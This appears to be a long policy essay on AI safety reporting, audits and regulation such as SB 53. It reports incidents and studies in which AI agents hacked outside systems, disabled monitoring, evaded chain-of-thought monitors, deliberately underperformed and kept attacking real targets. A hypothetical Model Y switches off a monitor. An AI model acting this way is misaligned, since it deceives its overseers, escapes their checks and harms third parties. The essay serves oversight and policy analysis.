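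The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Later that month, METR published vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

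Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a rule on confidential information while trying to give an evaluator an honest answer. A company also has to be able to discipline employees who leak secrets, or it will never give evaluators and their contacts much access. But whoever was right, colleagues who watched the dismissals could become more cautious the next time METR asks them a question.

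The law gives employees limited help. US law bars a listed company's officers from coercing or misleading its financial auditor, but that rule covers only audits of accounts. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

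Contracts could fill part of this gap. Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor could agree in writing which subjects employees may discuss, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone for answering honestly about them. The auditor could choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager present, and report if any of them were later dismissed. If the developer then fired an employee for breaking confidentiality, it could point to the rule the employee had broken, and other employees would know what they could still safely say.

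## What a reporting cycle should contain and when

Readers of an audit report need to know when the next one is due and which changes should bring it forward. Even if the auditor of Model X was independent and the developer's staff spoke freely, the report describes version 2.1 as it stood in November, and the developer now sells version 2.2.

A sensible principle is to recheck each claim as often as its subject changes. Suppose the developer changes Model X in some way that matters once a month on average, at unpredictable times. A yearly report would then be up to date for only about 8% of the year. A quarterly report would be up to date 32% of the time, and a monthly one 63%. The developer's procedure for approving releases changes far less often. If it changes about once every three years, a yearly report on it will be up to date 85% of the time. (For *n* changes per reporting period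 on average, the share is (1 − e^−*n*) ÷ *n*.)

A yearly report is therefore reasonable for governance, but the product changes too often for any affordable fixed schedule, so reports on it have to be issued when it changes.

### Dates, events and monitoring

Periodic reports suit things that change slowly, such as who can block a release and who can copy the model's weights. A fixed date also forces someone to check when nothing seems to have happened. Otherwise, a company may not notice that its security has gradually got worse.

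Other reports should follow an event, such as a release, a major update or an incident. Their weakness is that the developer usually decides what counts as an event.

The behaviour of a system in use needs continuous monitoring because it can change from day to day as people find new uses for the system. The developer of Model X might have reviewers check a random sample of its medical answers every day, and require an investigation if the share they mark as dangerous rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Nobody outside needs the daily figures, but the next periodic report should include the trend, and an investigation may need a report of its own.

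Deadlines for incident reports also depend on monitoring, because they usually run from the day the company discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore overlook an incident without missing a deadline. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, notes that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

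### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and ties some reporting duties to fixed dates and others to events. The text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

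Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their safety framework. They can put all this in a system card.

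SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so in its report, unless it had committed to using them in its framework. The developer must also explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so it largely controls the most important trigger for reporting.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. They don't have to announce a review that changed nothing, so if a company publishes no changes in a given year, an outsider can't tell whether it did the review.

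Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. These summaries are not public. An analysis for the State Assembly shows that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

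- someone tampers with, copies or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

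"Catastrophic" here means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The late amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. As a result, a developer that discovers thieves have copied its best model has no duty to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody gets hurt, by which time the warning would be of little use.

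SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes a false statement, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or breaks its own framework. Late amendments lowered that limit from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers.

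### What happened in 2026

An early dispute concerned what a framework meant. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An auditor could have prevented the dispute by asking OpenAI to define the requirement before the release.

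Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. One might have argued that the hack fell under the fourth category, deception, but only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

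OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had opposed before it passed, to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal covers conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but not an agent that deceives its own developer and stays inside the company.

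California then investigated under its general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

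The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. A court has yet to decide who is right. But if the figure is accurate, the public would have learned more from a routine count of such incidents than from a law that requires disclosure only after a disaster.

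Outsiders can't yet tell how well companies comply with the confidential parts of SB 53. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the law's fourth kind of incident. There is no public record of whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027.

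ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, had predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 gets companies to disclose their intentions. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required audits.

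On the other side, Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reports leave companies room to experiment and let the state base later rules on demonstrated risks. That argument depends on incident reporting working well, because the state would learn about those risks from the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before regulating further. But it concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the field of outside evaluation.

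### New York, the EU and Anthropic

New York and Illinois have followed California, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to resemble SB 53 more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a reporting calendar, it differs mainly in giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A draft bill in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody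 has formally introduced it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the model by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. Developers generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, listing what changed and why. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

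Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates until it has resolved the incident. California allows 15 days for any incident that doesn't put lives at imminent risk, and makes later updates optional. The code is better designed, because a short first report can warn others while the investigation continues.

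*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the AI Act, and notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. But similar incidents may not be reportable in future, because the Act's duties cover models on the EU market and it is uncertain how they apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together rather than a single release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it is supposed to explain how that model changes the analysis. The policy also calls for outside review in some circumstances, and METR has reviewed several of the reports.

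| Source | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Before or at release | Uses and limits; large developers add risk results and evaluators' involvement | Public |
| SB 53 | Material change to the framework | 30 days | New text and justification | Public |
| SB 53 | Internal use of models | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | State, in confidence |
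| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Date, short description and why it qualifies | State, or another authority in an emergency |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | Date, description and why it qualifies | State |
| EU code | Model goes on sale | By that date | Full model report | AI Office |
| EU code | Time since the last model report | Usually six months, for the most capable models | Updated report and list of changes | AI Office |
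| EU code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | First report, then updates | AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy | Time since the last risk report | Three to six months | Risks across the company's models | Public, with redactions |

Anthropic's schedule gives the public more information than SB 53 does, especially about models in internal use. But the schedule is the company's own policy, and Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so a late risk report wouldn't necessarily break the law. Three months can also be a long time. When METR judged this autumn that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, it had already tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer and more capable model.

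### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro card

When a report arrives late, people may use the model without the information in it, as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that the card would come with general availability, but within a week it had opened the model to people with free accounts.

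On 6 May Google replaced this version with an updated one. The March version was the newest for 42 days and had no card for more than half of that time, so a business that chose it in its first three weeks did so without Google's account of the risks.

The first card was only six pages long and had little about dangerous abilities. Google later disclosed, in fuller documentation, that the model had set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyber-attacks. Google had set this warning below the level it considers critical, and thought a model might reach that level within the next few months. A security team would have wanted to know this in March, although nobody has shown that the delay caused an attack.

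SB 53 would now make it harder to use the word "experimental" in this way. Under the law, sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, but a company would struggle to argue that a free public app fits that exception. Google's delay was 16 business days, one more than the EU code allows for the full report to the AI Office.

### What each issue should carry

Punctual reports can still omit the information that readers need most. The examples below are for a report on Model X, version 2.2.

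| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version covered | Version 2.2, with the safeguards in force on 1 February 2027 |
| Changes since the last issue | More training on chemistry; same biology filter |
| Results, including bad ones | Biology trial: 8% improvement, up from 6%; one of four teams got past the filter |
| Incidents | Two serious ones, found by reviewing 1% of conversations |
| Unmet commitments | The repeat trial promised for January has not begun; it is now due in April |
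| Scope and level of any audit | Biological misuse only, at AAL-1 |
| Auditor's reservations | No access to training data; only two staff interviews |
| Validity conditions | The model, its filters and its tools stay as tested |
| Expiry | When any condition fails, or on 1 August 2027 |

The changes should come near the top of the report so that readers of the previous one can go straight to them. The 8% result is below the 10% limit and would look reassuring on its own, but readers who also see the earlier figure can tell that another increase of the same size would reach the limit.

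Developers are more likely to leave out unmet commitments than anything else in a report. A developer that misses a deadline can stop mentioning it, and few readers will compare the new report with last year's. One remedy is to number every commitment and list it in each report until the developer has met it or publicly withdrawn it, with a reason.

If there is an audit, the auditor should write a separate report, and the developer should not paraphrase its conclusion. Besides the subject, criteria, conclusion and date, the audit report should list what the auditor did, what it asked for and didn't get, who paid for the audit, and which problems the developer fixed before publication. It should also include the developer's reply to each criticism and describe any redactions. SB 53 already requires developers to describe the character of redactions in the documents it covers, justify them,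 and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor could also state whether any of its conclusions depend on the redacted text.

### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits lapse automatically, which works only if the conditions for staying valid are specific. A condition such as "no material changes" would leave the developer to decide whether its own audit was still valid. But if every small adjustment invalidated the audit, it might lapse within a day.

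For Model X, the auditor could list the changes that would probably alter the result: further training, a looser biology filter, or a new tool that lets the model act outside the chat window. The developer might also make a change that isn't on the list, such as using a compressed copy of the model to speed up answers, and the copy might behave differently. For such cases, the auditor could specify a short set of tests and treat the audit as still valid if the results stay close to the original ones.

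A conclusion can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. Someone may publish a new way around the filter, or people may build better software for getting difficult work out of the model. This is a particular concern for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't add safeguards to copies that others hold. Every conclusion about misuse therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of conditions.

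To cover the time between SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on a company's controls, the company may send customers a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the last audit period ended. The letter is useful for a few months, but the auditor gives no assurance on it, so customers should treat it as the company's own claim.

When an audit lapses, the developer should say so on the page where it published the report. Otherwise customers will keep finding the old conclusion and relying on it.

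### One year for the developer of Model X

Suppose the developer of Model X is a large frontier developer that also sells in New York and the EU. In 2027 it releases two versions, has one incident, and uses a stronger model, Model Y, only for its own research. The third column lists the main duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, assuming the developer has signed the code.

| Date | Event | Main duties | What a good cycle would add |
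|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The yearly review tightens the biology limit from 10% to 9% | Publish the new framework and the reason by 14 February | A dated notice even if nothing had changed |
| 2 March | Model X 3.0 goes on sale | Public report the same day; full report to the AI Office | A summary of an outside audit, with its expiry rule |
| 10 April | Staff begin to use Model Y | Summary of any risk assessment to California by 30 June, the next quarterly date | An outside check before wide use, and a short public notice |
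| 8 June | Staff discover that Model Y switched off a monitor and broke into another company's server | If the incident qualifies, report to New York by 11 June, the AI Office by 13 June and California by 23 June | A warning to the other company the same day, and a public notice within days |
| 2 September | Six months since the report on 3.0 | Updated report to the AI Office | A public version with the changes marked |
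| 18 October | Model X 3.1 replaces 3.0 | New public report and a report to the AI Office | New tests; the audit of 3.0 lapses |
| December | End of the year | None | An audit of governance and security, including the incident in June |

The developer uses Model Y for 81 days before its summary to California is due, and the incident happens in that time. If the incident doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident, the state may first hear of Model Y three weeks after the break-in. The public may hear nothing. A company usually gives its newest and most capable model to its own staff first, so this gap can occur when the risk is least understood.

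It is also unclear whether the June incident qualifies. Judging by California's view of the Hugging Face hack, breaking into the server is not enough on its own. Switching off the monitor might be enough if the developer concludes that Model Y was deceiving it and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A company could honestly decide either way, and it has reasons to decide that it doesn't have to report. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's computer, would leave less room for judgement.

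The incident should also affect the report on Model X. If the developer trained both models in a similar way, version 3.0 might be able to evade its monitor too. The auditor of 3.0 could have included a validity condition requiring a new test after a serious failure in a closely related model. With a calendar organised only by product, nobody would have to recheck Model X until September.

### Would frequent reports become routine paperwork?

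Companies that report frequently tend to copy the last report and change the dates. Staff then spend time on documents that few people read, and readers may stop looking for bad news among the standard phrases. There is good evidence for this in finance. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared American companies' annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Most of the text stayed much the same. Companies that changed it more than usual tended to have worse results afterwards, and investors were slow to notice. Buying shares in companies whose filings changed little and betting against those whose filings changed a lot could have earned up to 22% a year more than the risk would explain.

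The study supports both sides of the argument. Even people with money at stake missed important news in routine reports, which is a reason not to demand more of them. But a reader could find the news by comparing two issues, which is possible only if companies report regularly and is easier if they have to list the changes themselves. The public can't make this comparison with California's quarterly summaries of internal use, because only the state can read them.

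A shortage of skilled evaluators is a bigger obstacle to frequent checks than money. METR spent about ten weeks on its first review of an Anthropic report, and if every developer wanted such a review four times a year, the reviews would have to become less thorough. Brundage and colleagues estimate that two audits a year at AAL-1 would cost up to $1.2 million, or about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company classified as large under SB 53.

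The developer of Model X could save its evaluators' time by keeping most periodic reports to a page or two that lists changes, incidents and missed commitments. The evaluators could then concentrate on releases, serious incidents and major new internal models. Each year they could also examine one other subject in depth, without telling the developer far in advance which one. If a section has stayed the same for several reports, the auditor should check whether it is still true. If it is, the developer can replace it with a link to the last full version and the date of the check.

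## How readers judge whether a published claim is substantive

A published claim is credible to the extent that the developer would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. A developer can therefore publish every report on time and still give readers little reason to believe it. Suppose a report on Model X concludes that the model stays below its biological-misuse threshold. Few readers can check the trial behind that conclusion, but they can all ask whether the developer would have published the same sentence about a model above the threshold. If it probably would have, the sentence should hardly change their minds.

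### How far a clean report should move a reader

If 100 of 200 models are safe and 100 are unsafe, a reader who knows nothing else about one of them should be 50% confident that it is safe. If safe models get a clean report 95% of the time and unsafe ones 80% of the time, there will be 175 clean reports, 95 of them for safe models. A clean report should therefore raise the reader's confidence only to about 54%.

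Suppose a stricter process gives clean reports to 90 of 100 safe models and 10 of 100 unsafe ones. Readers' confidence that a model with a clean report is safe then rises to 90%. The stricter process fails twice as many safe models, which is hard on their developers, but its clean reports are much stronger evidence of safety.

Bayes' rule applies whatever the reader's starting level of confidence. The reader multiplies the starting odds that the claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, for the lenient process and 90 ÷ 10, or 9, for the strict one. A loyal customer who starts at 90% confidence ends at 91% after a lenient report and 99% after a strict one. A critic who starts at 10% ends at 12% after a lenient report and 50% after a strict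 one.

A failing result from a lenient process is more informative than a passing one. The lenient process fails 5 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so a model that fails has an 80% chance of being unsafe.

Several clean reports are stronger evidence than one only if each could be wrong independently of the others. Five lenient reports with independent errors would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 70%. If all five rely on a test that the model can detect, they may raise it little more than a single report would.

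Nobody knows these rates for a real developer. Readers can estimate them roughly from how often the developer has published bad results and how often outsiders have found problems it missed. They can also look for features of a report that would be hard to produce if the claim were false.

### Marks of substance and how to fake them

One sign of a substantive claim is that it is precise enough to be proved wrong. "We take biological risk seriously" is compatible with any trial result. But a bad result would contradict "People who used Model X completed at most 10% more of the steps", so a developer with that result would have to lie or write about something else.

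A developer can make a claim look precise by reporting an exact score on a test that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe what looks like an accidental case. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a virology exam with one correct choice per question, and it scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which wrote the exam, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a dangerous skill that the original scores didn't show.

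A substantive claim relies on a threshold set before the trial. Otherwise the developer can see a result of 8% and then set the limit at 10%. Even with a threshold set in advance, the developer can repeat the trial in private and publish only the best result. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing one trial, running five raises its chance of passing at least once to 41%, and a clean report that should have justified 90% confidence now justifies 71%. The developer can rule this out by publishing a dated plan that states the limit and the number of trials, and then reporting every trial.

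A published claim is more credible when it describes the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, because a false result is riskier to publish if a rival or a university might rerun the test. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to tell whether someone softened the negative findings. Even a long appendix can leave out an important condition, such as whether the filters were on. A developer may also describe its method fully but test a version without filters that nobody else can obtain. Readers should therefore check whether anyone outside the developer has repeated the test.

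**Adverse results.** A developer that reports few adverse results may be hiding them. Admissions are more convincing when they damage the developer's own case, because a developer can easily fake candour by admitting something harmless, such as that its model sometimes refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra discloses that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on monitoring the model's chain of thought as a second line of defence. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Readers have reason to treat the disclosure as substantive, because a company that wanted only to look candid would have picked a less awkward fact.

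A claim is more credible if the developer faces a substantial expected penalty for getting it wrong, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk. If the developer thinks it has a one in 20 chance of being caught, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, much less than the price of even a basic audit. A sentence such as "we hold ourselves accountable" doesn't make a claim more credible, because it gives nobody a right to compensation. A contract that lets customers claim a refund if the statement proves false would, particularly if they can run tests themselves.

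A determined developer could fake all of these. But it would need to rig a test, invent a plan, withhold the right detail and keep the staff involved quiet, which is much harder than writing a vague sentence.

### What system cards leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) turns several of these marks into a checklist of 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. For example, a report should state how many questions the test had, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, how human experts score on it, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The criteria cover the reporting, so a bad test can meet them if the developer describes it fully.

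Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts scored the description separately. The three authors then settled disagreements by discussion or, occasionally, by vote, and invited the companies to object.

OpenAI's description of one laboratory-protocol test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and its description of a set of long biology questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best description met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

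The developers could improve a lot by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one card had a description that was at least partly adequate, and for eight of those, a fully adequate one. No card met the other seven. None included a sample question or a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and none specified a result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Unless a card specifies such a result, readers can't tell whether the developer would have reached the same conclusion regardless of the test results.

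Omitting a comparison can change how readers understand a correct result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers saw a model somewhat better than the last one. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology exam. Even so, a biosecurity official who was told that the model is about as good as an expert would make very different decisions from one who was told that it is slightly better than the last model.

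The study is limited to three cards, which the researchers chose partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average card at the time was probably worse. The cards came out before the checklist, and later ones may be better. McCaslin also helped to write the checklist, and many of the scores required judgement. The researchers published their reasons for each score, so others can dispute them.

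Now that developers know the criteria, a high score will become weaker evidence of good intentions, since a developer can fill in every checklist item for an easy test. The completed checklist will still help specialists notice that the test was easy. A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still meet the criterion if an outside party who has seen the detail vouches for it.

### The AI Safety Index

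The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies as a whole. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

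| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

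Most companies got lower grades for assessing risks than for sharing information, and none got higher. This fits the suspicion that publishing is easier than testing, but the grades may not be strictly comparable because the two areas have different indicators and partly different graders.

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. If five experts graded each area, raising one expert's grade by one step, say from C to C+, would add about 0.01 to the overall score, so two such changes among 30 grades would have restored the C+. Readers can't check how much the experts disagreed, because individual grades are confidential. Each expert also chose how to weigh the indicators within each area.

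Some indicators measure things other than safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which only five of the nine did. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company can disagree with that policy and still test its models well. The experts also counted military work as a current harm, and a reader who wants democracies to have AI weapons would score it differently.

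The most serious problem, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. An unexposed false claim therefore earns the same credit as a true one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The Index is more useful as a record of whether companies keep their pledges. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Readers can't see this history from the latest system card alone, and it is a good reason to give the next pledge less weight.

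The graders' evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before the two highest-scoring companies disclosed serious incidents that had already happened. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic first disclosed break-ins on 30 July. One of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission during a training run, which OpenAI disclosed on 26 August. The ranking may still be right, since lower-scoring companies may have had similar incidents and never looked for them.

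### What readers notice

Experiments suggest that people respond to labels. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 people chosen to match the census. A label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially for high-stakes uses. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

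In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski and colleagues (*In Seal We Trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood this kind least.

These experiments measured whether trust rose, but they couldn't show whether it rose by the right amount, which depends on how often the certifier would approve a bad system. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. The likelihood ratio was below one, so shoppers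 should have trusted a site less for having the seal.

Evidence from sustainability reports suggests that some readers notice the level of assurance. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, gave MBA students reports that differed in whether they had been assured, by whom and at what level. Assurance made the environmental and social information seem more reliable, and the students had the most confidence when a leading accounting firm gave reasonable assurance. Accountants would consider this the right response to the level of assurance. It is harder to judge whether the firm's name should matter, because a large firm may be more careful but a specialist might know more about a subject such as river pollution.

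MBA students in an experiment have the assurance statement in front of them and a reason to read it, unlike a customer who sees "independently audited" in an advertisement. The expectation gap in financial auditing suggests that the public often assumes an audit covers more than it does. None of these studies tested whether readers notice that an audit left out the risk they care about. In a simple experiment, researchers could give two groups the same clean conclusion on Model X, tell one group that the audit covered cyber-attacks and the other that it didn't, and ask both how safe the model is from hackers. If both groups gave the same answers, developers would need to put the scope in the headline.

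Ignoring the level of assurance can make readers far too confident. A reader who assumes every audit is like the strict process above will be 90% confident after a clean report from the lenient process, when only 54% confidence is justified.

### One stronger and one weaker passage

Two passages published within five weeks of each other in 2026 show how the marks apply. Both are about models that attack outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in July.

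OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) contains the stronger claim. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been working on in July, and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra attacked them in none.

The weaker claim comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, so Anthropic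 mainly blamed the test set-up.

| Mark | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on the cause of its incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | 56% against zero, under stated conditions | "Closer to" one of two categories with no sharp boundary |
| Prior threshold | None stated for this test | None stated |
| Method | Source of the tasks and state of the safeguards, but no number of tests in the text | Detailed account of each incident, and a promise to release one transcript |
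| Adverse results | A model on sale attacked decoys in most tests | One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real |
| Penalty or check | Outsiders can run their own decoy tests on the released model | METR was in talks to review all the transcripts |

Anthropic did as well as OpenAI on several criteria, and arguably better on adverse results. In its document, Anthropic was candid about what had happened, and only the interpretation was weak.

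Readers can ask how likely a passage would be to appear if its claim were false. If OpenAI ran 50 tests, a model that went for the decoys as often as Sol would almost certainly fail at least one, so Astra's perfect result is strong evidence that it behaves better than Sol under these conditions. But a model that went for the decoys 2% of the time would still have a 36% chance of passing all 50. Astra may also have recognised the decoys, and OpenAI itself cautions that the figures don't describe normal use.

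Anthropic's main evidence was that the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. This did little to show whether they believed it, because a model looking for an excuse to carry on would write the same thing.

By September Anthropic had run experiments in which it restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of the model the same outputs from the outside systems without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the model's reasoning had been biased and its behaviour reckless, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude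 believed.

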